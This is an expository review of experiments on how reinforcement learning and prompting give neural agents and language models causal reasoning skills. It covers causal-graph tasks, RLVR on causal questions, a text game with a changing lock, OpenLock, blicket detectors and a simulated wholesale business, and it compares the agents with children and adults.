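The inner loop can use a different method from the outer one. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer on many mazes, with an outer loop that used the correct moves instead of reward. With its weights fixed, the network then read a record of exploration in a new maze. In simple grids it did almost as well as possible once the record contained a single visit to the goal, and it often took shortcuts that weren't in the record. Fang and Rajan found that the network stored intermediate results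 while reading the record and looked them up when it had to move, which differs from both standard model-free learning and standard model-based planning.

Dasgupta and colleagues used reward in the outer loop. They trained an LSTM with a model-free actor-critic method closely related to the one used to train the agent that ran to the corner in *Invest*.

### Four experiments and a choice

Each system had five variables. A variable could depend on any earlier one with a weight of 1, 0 or −1, which allows 59,049 different graphs. Its value was the weighted sum of the variables it depended on, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One variable with no causes within the system was hidden, so the network received the values of only the other four.

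In the main version of the task, the network chose a visible variable at each of the first four steps. The program set that variable to 5, and the network saw what happened to the others. Before the last step, the program signaled that it would set one visible variable to −5. The network then chose a variable and received its value as the reward.

A random choice earns −1.25 on average, because one of the four variables is always −5 and the others average zero. An agent that only avoids the −5 earns about 0. A Q-learning agent that ignored its observations scored −1.25, and one that saw the current observation but had no memory scored 0.08. An agent can earn much more only by using what it found out earlier in the episode.

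After training, Dasgupta and colleagues froze the network's weights and tested it on 408 graphs they had kept out of training. They had chosen 12 graphs at random and added every graph with the same structure but different labels. Four possible final interventions per graph gave 1,632 test episodes. They trained eight copies of each kind of agent.

### Seeing −5 and setting −5

A three-variable example shows why the last step requires causal knowledge. Suppose A affects B, and B affects C:

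B = −A + noise

C = −0.4 × B + noise

A varies around 0, and A and both noise terms have the same standard deviation. (The experiment had no weights of −0.4, but using one here keeps the example to three variables.) The program sets B to −5, and the agent has to choose between A and C.

An agent that treats the −5 as an observation will infer A from B. A and the noise contribute equally to the variation in B, so the best guess is that each accounts for half of the −5, which puts A at 2.5. But setting B from outside removes the arrow from A to B, so A stays near 0. The effect on C is the same in both cases.

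| Variable | Expected value if B is observed at −5 | Expected value if B is set to −5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| Better choice | A | C |

An agent that knows every correlation perfectly but confuses seeing with setting will choose A and earn about 0 instead of 2.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the network saw no interventions before the last step. In the most successful version, it chose a variable and was shown a case in which that variable happened to be 5, as if looking up an extreme case in a large set of records. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the network with a baseline that used the exact correlations in each system but treated the final −5 as an observation, like the agent that chose A.

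The network earned significantly more than this player (p = 0.00006), although it had seen only four cases from each system. It did better only when the variable set to −5 had at least one cause. This is strong evidence that the network distinguished setting a variable from seeing its value, because the two lead to the same expectations when the variable has no causes. A network that was merely better at estimating correlations would not be expected to gain only in episodes where the variable had a cause.

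In the second experiment, the network could make real interventions in the first four steps. Overall, it did only slightly better than the network that had looked up cases (p = 0.06), but it did clearly better when the hidden variable affected both the variable set to −5 and another variable (p = 0.00001).

Two small systems that follow the experiment's rules show why. H is the hidden variable:

- System 1: B = H + noise, and C = H + noise
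- System 2: B = H + noise, and C = B − H + noise

In both systems, B and C each have a variance of 0.02, and their covariance is 0.01. An agent therefore can't tell the systems apart from records of B and C, however many it has. But setting B to −5 leaves C near 0 in the first system and moves it to about −5 in the second, so an agent that can set B to 5 even once can tell which system it is in.

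In the third experiment, the network had to answer a counterfactual question by choosing the variable that would have been highest in the previous step if the program had set a different value then. The program therefore reused the noise from that step.

Suppose C and D both equal −B plus their own noise. The program sets B to 5, and the network receives the values −4.9 for C and −5.05 for D. The noise must have been 0.1 for C and −0.05 for D. If the program had set B to −5 instead, C would have been 5.1 and D 4.95, so C is the better choice. An agent that has learned only the average effects would predict 5 for both and have to guess. Working out the noise is an example of abduction, which means inferring the hidden circumstances of a case from what happened.

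The counterfactual network earned more reward than the network from the second experiment (p = 0.00002), but only when two or more variables tied for the highest average and noise determined which was best. The possible gain in these cases was small, because choosing the better of two tied variables that differ only in their own noise earns about 0.06 more on average than guessing.

In all three experiments, networks that chose their own first four steps did better than networks that took those steps at random. Training with a reward at the end of the episode had therefore also taught the first group which information to look for.

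### What the network didn't have to learn

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning can arise from model-free reinforcement learning, and their experiments support this. They also say the network learned do-calculus, a set of formal rules for deriving the effects of interventions from observations. The network's scores show that its choices often agreed with the right answer, but they can't show that it learned do-calculus, because a network can choose correctly by another method, as the transformer in the mazes did.

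The way the graphs were generated may also have made the task easier. Each variable in the list could depend only on earlier ones. Unless the program shuffled the list between episodes, the network could have learned that, in every episode, setting a variable never changes the ones before it. Knowing this would have been enough to avoid the mistake of choosing A in the example. It would not have been enough to work out which later variables respond, or to distinguish the two systems with a hidden cause, so it can't explain all of the results.

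The systems were small, and in the main experiments every effect was linear. Dasgupta and colleagues also tested systems with six variables and systems with effects that included squared values. In both cases, networks that could intervene still beat those that could only observe. The test graphs were new but had the same kinds of parts as the training graphs.

The network also received a list of separate variables and an action for setting each one. An agent that learns from a screen has to discover that a ball and a paddle are separate things, and it usually can't set the ball's position.

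The most important limit is that the reward depended on answering causal questions correctly. Every episode ended with an intervention, so confusing seeing with setting regularly lost reward. Few ordinary tasks are like this. The experiment shows that reward can teach a network to reason about causes when the task requires it, which is weaker than showing that reward training usually does so. (Reward isn't necessary either, since other networks have learned to experiment by imitating an expert.)

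### Causal questions for language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cause and effect before any reward training. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what reward training adds. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer.

Each question described a system of ten variables, each either 0 or 1, and listed every arrow and every probability. The model had to calculate the probabilities for one variable in one of three situations:

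- association, after observing the value of another variable
- intervention, after somebody set another variable
- counterfactual, after observing one variable, if somebody had then set another

The networks earned most of their reward for correct answers, which had to be within 0.01 of the true probabilities, and the rest for using the right format.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using GRPO with 32 sampled answers per question. For comparison, they trained other copies to state the correct probabilities without writing out any reasoning. They tested the models on new systems and left out questions where ignoring the observation or intervention would hardly change the answer.

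| Question | Model size | Before training | Reward training | Training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 3B | 16.5% | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| Intervention | 7B | 51.0% | 90.4% | 58.2% |
| Intervention | 32B | 89.4% | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| Association | 3B | 7.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| Association | 7B | 18.6% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| Association | 32B | 58.7% | 78.0% | 48.0% |
| Counterfactual | 3B | 3.7% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
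| Counterfactual | 7B | 7.3% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| Counterfactual | 32B | 11.0% | 16.4% | 18.1% |

Questions about association were harder than questions about intervention here because the models had complete information about the system. An observation requires reasoning backwards to its likely causes, while an intervention removes arrows from the causal graph, which often shortens the calculation.

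The comparison with training on answers is a little unfair, because those models couldn't write out their reasoning. Lu and colleagues therefore also trained the 7B model on its own correct solutions, including the reasoning. It reached 75.8 percent on intervention questions, well below the 90.4 percent from reward training.

### A skill that transfers, and one that doesn't develop

Each model trained on only one kind of question, so Lu and colleagues could test whether it improved on the others. These are the results of reward training for the 7B model:

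| Trained on | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 51.0% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Intervention | 90.4% | 39.7% | 12.5% |
| Association | 87.5% | 57.4% | 14.7% |
| Counterfactual | 86.3% | 40.9% | 13.6% |

Training on association questions improved the model's answers to intervention questions almost as much as training on intervention questions did. The model had probably become better at the calculations that all three kinds of question share, such as summing over the possible values of other variables. The steps it wrote out support this explanation. Another language model judged that 40 percent of a sample of intervention answers contained derivation errors before training and 16 percent did afterwards. These errors included misapplying a rule of probability as well as treating an intervention as an observation.

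Training on counterfactual questions raised accuracy on intervention questions from 51 to 86 percent but barely improved accuracy on counterfactual questions. Lu and colleagues read samples of the models' written reasoning and found no attempt to reason about the observed and imagined worlds together, even after training. A hint describing how to do this made little difference.

The training questions may be part of the problem. When Lu and colleagues removed the counterfactual test questions that didn't require careful use of the observation and intervention, only 712 of the 8,000 remained. If the training questions were similar, a model could earn most of the available reward without full counterfactual reasoning.

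The models did much better on counterfactual questions about systems with only three or four variables that affected one another deterministically. The 32B model answered about 99 percent of these correctly before training, and counterfactual training raised the 7B model's score from 67 to 85 percent. The models could therefore answer simple counterfactual questions, but not ones that also required a long calculation about unobserved random factors.

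After training, 80 percent of the 3B model's sampled answers to intervention questions made no attempt to sum over other variables, up from 36 percent before training. Its attempts at a full calculation had rarely succeeded, so guessing probably earned it at least as much reward.

### Counterfactual questions about programs

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, had more success with counterfactual training. Their questions were about short computer programs with a hidden number. Suppose a program draws a whole number r from 2 to 8 and then follows these rules:

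- if x is above 15 and r is below 5, return x + r
- if x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, return x × r
- otherwise, return r − x

The program returned 23 when x was 20, which is possible only if r = 3. If x had been 10, it would therefore have returned 3 − 10 = −7. Running the program again can't establish this, because a new run might draw a different r.

Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on simple programs with if-then rules. One group learned by GRPO, and another learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. These are the shares of questions that the 7B model answered exactly right:

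| Test programs | Before training | Imitation | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer if-then programs | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Repeating loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reward training also improved answers to word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unknown service fee, while imitation did not. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that reward training transfers and imitation does not, but the contrast in the scores is less sharp. Imitation helped with two of the three new kinds of program, and after reward training the model still got more than 90 percent of the programs with loops wrong.

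Counterfactual training may have worked better here because the models could find the hidden number by trying a few values, whereas Lu and colleagues' questions required long sums of probabilities.

A third study, *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), tested whether such a skill depends on familiar subject matter by training a 3B model on questions about systems whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. The model attempted each question, a program checked the answer, and the model then trained on its own correct solutions. Its accuracy rose from 14.7 to 39.2 percent on new systems of the same kind, and from 18.3 to 31.1 percent on systems with medical terms, which it had never trained on. The gain on medical systems can't come from memorizing facts about the variables. But a newer 4B model with none of this training scored 39.6 percent on them, so general improvements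 in language models had helped more there than the special training.

In all three studies, the questions included the rules of the system. The models learned to work out the consequences of stated causes, while Dasgupta and colleagues' network had to find the causes by experimenting.

### When the key stops working

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied an agent that has to learn from its own actions. In their text game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same word, "nothing", so the agent can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

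The right belief can be calculated exactly. If the lock changes with probability ν (nu), then after k failures with the key the probability that it has changed is

π(k) = ν / [ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ]

With ν = 0.05, π is 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. If the agent has one attempt left, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44 percent. An ideal agent therefore switches to the hammer after the key fails twice.

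Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written-out games. The player in these games switched tools with a probability equal to its belief that the lock had changed. The researchers therefore knew exactly what the models had learned from. They then trained the models further with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time.

| Chance that the lock changes | Failures so far | Correct belief that it has changed | Chance of choosing hammer before reward training | After reward training |
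|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before reward training, the models' choices closely matched the correct belief. Reward training made the models more decisive, so they chose the hammer less often when the key was the better choice and more often when it wasn't. Although the key earned most of the rewards, training didn't simply strengthen the old habit.

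The models also became harder to interpret. Before reward training, a model's chance of choosing the hammer showed its estimate of the probability that the lock had changed. Afterwards, a 77 percent chance of choosing the hammer no longer meant that this estimate was 77 percent.

### A rare action has to succeed often enough

In those games, the player often switched at the right time. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues next made timely switching rare by replacing most of the games with ones in which the player kept using the key until it had failed four times. They then repeated the reward training.

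When the games included a switch in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. Reward training made those models worse, cutting the small probability they had given the hammer by a quarter to a half.

The researchers tested the models on nine of the game's obstacles, each with its own usual tool. When the usual tool failed, the models usually learned to switch to the alternative on all nine obstacles (53 of 210 runs) or on none (138 runs). They learned to switch on only some obstacles in the other 19 runs. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during reward training, yet its chance of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned a general rule of trying the other tool when the usual one fails.

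The reason some runs failed lies in how GRPO scores answers. It compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so a group teaches the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If q is the chance that a single attempt does so and the group has N attempts, the chance that the group is useful is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Summing this over all the groups gives the expected number of successful groups before training starts. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch when that number was about 10, a 50% chance when it was 35, and a 90% chance when it was 80.

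This explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, 5 percent of the problems have a changed lock, and one attempt in 100 on those problems switches and wins:

| Attempts per group | Problems | With a changed lock | Chance that such a group succeeds | Successful groups expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 3.9% | 50 |
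| 256 | 400 | 20 | 92% | 18 |

Groups of 256 almost always find the hammer when it works, but there are only 20 chances to learn from it. Nine of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the result for groups of 256 to 10 of 10.

Some runs that had failed to learn to switch did so with more training. At the level where switches appeared in one of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when given four or eight times as much training, almost exactly the number predicted from the count. A failure to switch is therefore weak evidence that reward training can't teach switching, or that the model doesn't represent the possibility that the lock has changed.

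The count may help explain why reward training didn't teach Lu and colleagues' 3B model to calculate, since its full calculations rarely succeeded. But their reward checked only the final answer, so it could also reinforce a lucky guess or a wrong method. In the key game, the hammer wins only when the lock has actually changed.

The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. Slower learning, for example, required two to three times as many successful groups. The largest model had only 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tested OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained language model, on single decisions from the game. After one failure, its final version switched 95 percent of the time when it had a weak expectation about which tool should work, and 74 percent when it had a strong one. But it won only 60 percent of games in the normal world, mostly because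 it gave invalid commands, so the researchers couldn't yet test whether the count predicts what reward training would teach it.

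## Locked doors and detector machines: agents compared with people

In OpenLock, the player has to work out a whole mechanism, not just choose between two tools as in the text game with the locked chest. The player is in a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door, and has to find out which levers unlock the door and in what order. *Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018) used this task to compare students with a reinforcement-learning agent.

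### One room and its solutions

Each attempt allows three actions, enough to push two levers and then the door. The room then resets. The player has 30 attempts to find every combination that opens the door. Three or four of the levers are grey and are part of the mechanism. The others are white and never move, but the player has to discover this.

Suppose the grey levers are at the left, top, right and bottom. In a common-cause room, only the left lever moves at first. Pushing it releases the other three, and any one of those unlocks the door. The solutions are:

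- left, top, door
- left, right, door
- left, bottom, door

A player who starts with the top lever sees nothing happen and loses an action. After finding one solution, a player who understands the structure can keep the left lever and change only the second one.

In a common-effect room, the top, right and bottom levers all move freely, and each releases the left lever, which unlocks the door. The solutions are top-left, right-left and bottom-left, so the player should keep the second lever and change the first.

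In a new room, the levers are in different positions, so the old list of moves no longer works. Knowledge of the structure still helps if the structure is the same.

### Practice that helped students and hurt agents

Edmonds and colleagues tested 240 students in six groups. Two groups went straight to rooms with four working levers. The other four groups first practised in six rooms with three working levers each and then tried one room with four. For half of these students, the last room had the same structure as the practice rooms.

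In a common-cause room, students who had practised on common-cause rooms needed fewer attempts than those who had practised on common-effect rooms (p = 0.01). In a common-effect room, the second group needed fewer attempts (p < 0.001). Both groups had practised in the same number of rooms, so general familiarity with the levers can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the students had learned something about the structure.

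Edmonds and colleagues trained the agent by reward on the task itself, using Double-DQN, the form of Q-learning in the passive-learning experiments. The agent had 300 attempts in each room and went through the practice rooms 100 times. When it earned a reward only for each new solution, it learned nothing useful. With extra rewards for good first moves and penalties for pushing levers that couldn't move, it sometimes found all three solutions, but it failed more often as training went on.

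After practice in common-effect rooms, the agent opened the door in 42 percent of its attempts in larger common-effect rooms, compared with 16 percent after practice in common-cause rooms. In common-cause rooms, it succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts after either kind of practice. The first difference could reflect transfer of structure, but it is not clear evidence of it, because each room has only three solutions. Most of the successes must therefore have been repeats, and an agent can repeat one combination without understanding the others. The agent also had no memory of earlier attempts, which made it hard to search for solutions it had not yet found.

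In *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained six other model-free agents by reward on OpenLock. Each agent had up to 700 attempts per room and went through the six practice rooms 200 times, then five larger rooms 200 times. A2C, PPO and the related method TRPO learned to solve the larger rooms without practice on the smaller ones. By the end, the best agents needed about 10 attempts in common-cause rooms and 25 in common-effect rooms.

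Agents that practiced on the smaller rooms usually did worse in the larger ones than agents that had skipped the practice, an effect researchers call negative transfer. The only exception was A2C in common-cause rooms.

The training schedule may partly explain this. The agents made up to 840,000 attempts in the same six rooms, so they could earn high rewards by memorizing moves that were useless elsewhere. Dasgupta and colleagues' networks, which succeeded on held-out causal graphs, had trained on a new system in each episode. The OpenLock results therefore show that agents trained on reward can fail to learn a reusable structure when they practice in only a few fixed rooms, but not that they would fail with more varied rooms.

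Edmonds and colleagues also built a program that started with a short list of possible structures, including common cause and common effect. It tracked which colours and positions went with levers that moved, and updated its beliefs about the structure. With only one visit to each room and 30 attempts per visit, it performed much like the students. Edmonds and Qi, in *Decomposing Human Causal Learning*, describe human learning as a similar combination of simple associations and knowledge of structure. But the program's designers had supplied the possible structures, which an agent trained only by reward would have to discover.

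### Four language models in the same rooms

In April 2026, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, gave OpenLock to GPT-5.2, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Developers use reward in training such models, but Xiang and colleagues only prompted them and did not train them on the task. About 30 copies of each model tried each structure. These are the results when the models received text descriptions of the room, alongside the students' results from 2018:

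| Player | Common cause, solved | Attempts | Common effect, solved | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 65% | 19.4 | 65% | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 11.8 | 67% | 19.7 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 68% | 16.9 | 87% | 14.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 8.1 | 100% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 18.6 | 86% | 20.1 |

Pictures made the task harder for some models. With pictures alone, GPT-5.2 solved only 10 percent of common-effect rooms, while Gemini still solved every room.

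Xiang and colleagues argue that the models' uneven results on the two structures reveal biases that people don't have. The students' results in the table are consistent with this, since they don't differ significantly between the structures. But Edmonds and colleagues found that by their fifth room, students needed significantly more attempts in common-effect rooms, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini may share this difficulty with people.

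To test transfer, Xiang and colleagues used a new room with the same structure as an earlier one but a different layout. They added the three solutions from the earlier room to the prompt.

| Player | Attempts without earlier experience | Attempts with it | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20.7 | 13.9 | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | no |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | no |
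| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | no |

The timing of the improvement also differed between students and models. Students with practice found their first solution in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, but practice did not make any of the models significantly faster at finding theirs. Once Gemini had found one solution, it needed 1.13 more attempts to find the second, down from 3.30. DeepSeek also improved at that stage, from 7.52 attempts to 5.57.

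Xiang and colleagues conclude that people can use an abstract structure as soon as they enter a new room, while models can use one only after finding a solution there. They call the difference qualitative, not a matter of scale or data. That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the students had played six rooms themselves, while the models had only read the solutions to one room.

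Playing six rooms could teach students that only grey levers work, which would help them find the first solution sooner. Seven levers make 42 ordered pairs, three of which open the door. Somebody who tries the pairs in random order, without repeating any, needs 43/4, or about 10.8, attempts on average to find one. The four grey levers make only 12 pairs, so the average falls to 13/4, or about 3.3. Students could improve this much without knowing anything about common causes or common effects.

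The structure is most useful after the first solution, when the player has to decide which lever to keep, and that is when Gemini improved. Letting the models play six rooms, with either the same structure or the other one, would make a fairer comparison.

### Children and agents at the detector

Psychologists have used another puzzle, the blicket detector, since 2000 to study how children learn about causes. It is a machine that lights up when somebody puts the right objects on it. "Blicket" is an invented word for an object that can activate the machine. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket is enough. Under a conjunctive rule, the machine needs a combination. If A and B are blickets and C is not, the two rules give these results:

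| Objects on the machine | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | on | off |
| C alone | off | off |
| A and B | on | on |
| A and C, or B and C | on | off |
| All three | on | on |

The last row shows a problem with rewarding an agent for turning on the light. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the agent could always put every object on the machine. It would then earn every reward without finding out which objects were blickets.

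Eighty-five children aged four and five used a virtual detector. They turned it on within half a minute on average but explored for about three minutes in total. Of the children who had first watched demonstrations of both rules, 71 percent gathered enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32 percent of those who had watched ambiguous demonstrations.

An ideal learner that considered only the two rules would need about 3.5 tests on average. The children ran more tests, partly because they considered other possibilities. About two-thirds tried the same objects in a different order, which is sensible for someone who thinks order might matter.

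Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, trained A2C, PPO and Q-learning agents on a simpler version of the task. The agents received symbols instead of pictures and could place several objects at once. After exploring, they answered quiz questions about each object, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong one.

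When training included every possible arrangement, the A2C and PPO agents with memory learned much better than those without it. Q-learning with a table reached the maximum reward after only 70 episodes on average. But the table had a separate entry for each history of tests, so it was no help with a new history.

A2C and PPO did badly on arrangements they had not seen in training. They could still tell which kind of rule applied but not which objects were blickets. Kosoy and colleagues caution that the agents had very few arrangements to learn from. In one case, agents trained on two of the three arrangements under a rule and were tested on the third. If these were the three possible pairs of blickets, one object was a blicket throughout training. An agent trained on AB and AC, for example, could learn to call A a blicket every time, which would be wrong for BC.

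The researchers also trained decision transformers on recorded episodes. These networks learn to choose actions that go with a requested total reward, so they learned from records of reward rather than from their own rewarded actions. The maximum score was 3, and guessing would average 0:

| Records used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.16 |
| Random actions, with 5 steps of exploration before the quiz | 2.06 |
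| Random actions, with 15 steps of exploration before the quiz | 2.37 |
| A2C agents with memory | 0.14 |
| PPO agents with memory | 0.26 |

Half the time, random play reached the quiz after one step, so the first set of records contained little evidence. The trained agents' records also apparently contained too little exploration. Even random tests produced good results when there were more of them.

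These results show that an agent can earn full reward on familiar arrangements without learning a method that works on new ones. The agents and the children can't be ranked on one scale, because the children took a different test and weren't trained with rewards.

### Language models and rules that need two objects

Kosoy and colleagues also prompted two older language models, GPT-3 and PaLM, with test results. After demonstrations of both rules, the models usually chose the right rule, but GPT-3 often named too many objects. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reported poor results from LaMDA, another prompted model. The paper suggested that learning new causal structures might require exploring the real world, though later models have weakened that suggestion.

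GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* that language models reliably identified disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones. Adults show a similar bias when they watch a fixed set of tests.

Samiei and colleagues also gave their four-object machine to six language models, which they only prompted. Two of the objects worked. The table shows how often the models, and the adults who chose their own tests, identified both the rule and the exact objects:

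| Player | Either object is enough | Both objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 outscored the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally scored below the top human players on conjunctive rules, but they define top players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

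Conjunctive rules are hard to learn partly because they usually take more tests to establish, even for a learner with no bias against them. With four objects and two kinds of rule, there are 30 possible explanations, excluding those in which no object works. If object A alone turns on the machine, nine remain. If A and B turn it on together, 15 remain, because either object might have been enough on its own.

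Choosing their own tests also helped people recognize a conjunctive rule. Of those who chose their own tests, 82 percent picked the right rule, compared with 69 percent of those who watched a partner's tests. The language models always chose their own tests, so the experiment can't show whether this helped them.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts the blicket task to measure how well a model chooses its tests. For 45 turns, the model alternates between guessing the rule and running a test. The researchers compare how often it tests combinations that conflict with its guess and combinations that fit. A model that mostly tests combinations that fit may never discover that a simpler or broader rule is correct.

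A prompted model may also have seen similar puzzles during training. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of tasks for training language models by reward, includes a blicket puzzle in which the model reads test results and predicts another. In the published example, the question repeats the first test in the list, so a model could earn the reward by copying that test's result. Success on such a question would be weak evidence that reward had taught the model causal reasoning.

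### Adding structure around the model

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program around a model could help. The researchers, from the company Amigo AI, prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 without training it on the task. One version of the program guided the model through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and checking the answer. A fuller version also used a second model to look for signs that the current set of hypotheses was inadequate.

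Sonnet 4.5 solved all the ordinary disjunctive and conjunctive puzzles even without this help. The prompt named both kinds of rule, which may have made the conjunctive one easier to find.

The researchers then changed the rule partway through. At first, A and B together might turn on the machine, but after three successes only C would work. Each model ran 110 episodes. The plain model, which had no program, was right 87.3 percent of the time, the model with four stages 77.3 percent, and the model with the full program 89.1 percent. The full program therefore gave only two more correct answers than the plain model.

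Many errors came from stopping too soon. A model that submitted its answer straight after the third success had seen no evidence that the rule had already changed. The four-stage version did this in 22 percent of episodes, compared with 11 percent for the plain model and 9 percent for the full program.

The program helped more when the new rule required three objects together. In one set of tests, the full program was right in 100 percent of the episodes where the model kept experimenting after the change, compared with 80 percent for the plain model. In a larger set of tests, the four stages accounted for 94 percent of the gain in these episodes, while the second model mainly prevented early stopping.

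But the designers had told the second model to look for a rule that had worked and then stopped working, and had given Sonnet instructions for investigating the change. The gains show that Sonnet could use a new hypothesis when the program supplied it. The program did not reliably help when the order of objects mattered or when the right objects worked only 70 percent of the time, although its designers had written hypotheses for both cases.

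### The experience people bring

As in the Atari games, people bring years of experience to these tasks, while the A2C and PPO agents started with none. Even a four-year-old knows that an object can make something happen and that it may take two objects together to do so. The difference in how quickly agents and people learn is therefore weak evidence about which learning method is better at finding causes.

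The language models' results support this objection. Their training data included text about many locks and machines, and without any training on OpenLock, several of them solved it faster than students did.

Prior experience doesn't explain every result. The students who practised on different structures had similar experience of the world, so the difference between them is evidence of what they learned in the practice rooms. Prior experience also doesn't explain the agents' negative transfer, which is measured by comparing each agent with another that used the same algorithm and also started without human experience.

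A fairer test of what reward teaches would first train an agent with a memory on thousands of different mechanisms. The agent would then practise in six OpenLock rooms, as the students did, before trying a larger room with either the same structure or the other one.

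## Language-model agents facing delayed consequences in a simulated business

In OpenLock and the blicket tasks, a lever or machine responds at once. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes SMB Bench, a simulated business in which some consequences take weeks to appear. A language model buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and six regular customers, such as restaurants.

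Each morning the model can search the business records, compare suppliers' offers, place orders and write notes. It can also turn on "cover" for a customer, which means that if the warehouse runs short, the simulator buys the missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Without cover, the customer receives an incomplete delivery and a small compensation payment.

In some versions, short deliveries also make customers order less in later weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10 percent short reduce a customer's volume by two-thirds. Empty shelves also make demand harder to measure, because the records show only sales. If a product sold 9 kilograms on a day when its shelf was empty for 8 of the 16 opening hours, shoppers probably wanted about 18. A model that bases its next order on the 9 kilograms sold will run out again.

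### Worlds that look the same on the first day

Each of six businesses comes in three versions:

| Version | Short deliveries reduce later orders | Cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from day 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | no | no |
| Customer loss | yes | no |
| Supplier shock | yes | yes |

Everything the model can see on the first day is identical in all three, so it can't tell from the instructions or the opening records whether shortfalls will cost it customers. The quantity it has to discover is

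E(later orders | do(deliver in full)) − E(later orders | do(deliver short))

where E means the average. This is zero in the normal version and positive in the other two. A model that learns the difference from experience should come to protect customers more in the customer-loss version than in the normal one. A model that protects everybody by habit, or simply grows more cautious as the quarter goes on, should behave alike in both.

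Researchers can also test counterfactuals directly by returning the simulator to any morning and continuing with a different action under the same random events.

### A fixed rule beats most models

Sixteen models attempted each of the 18 tasks three times, which gave 859 valid runs.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Planner that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
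| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest) | −$8,667 |

The fixed rule estimates demand from the past 14 days and orders enough stock to last a day and a half beyond the next delivery. It keeps no notes and never adapts. But its designers built in a correction for empty shelves, so it already accounts for one of the causal facts that the models have to work out.

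All nine models that Bansal and colleagues studied in detail bought less produce than the fixed rule, by 5 to 42 percent. The models wrote down a demand forecast in 136 cases, and in 107 of those they stocked less than 60 percent of it. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase, then ran out on nine of the next ten days.

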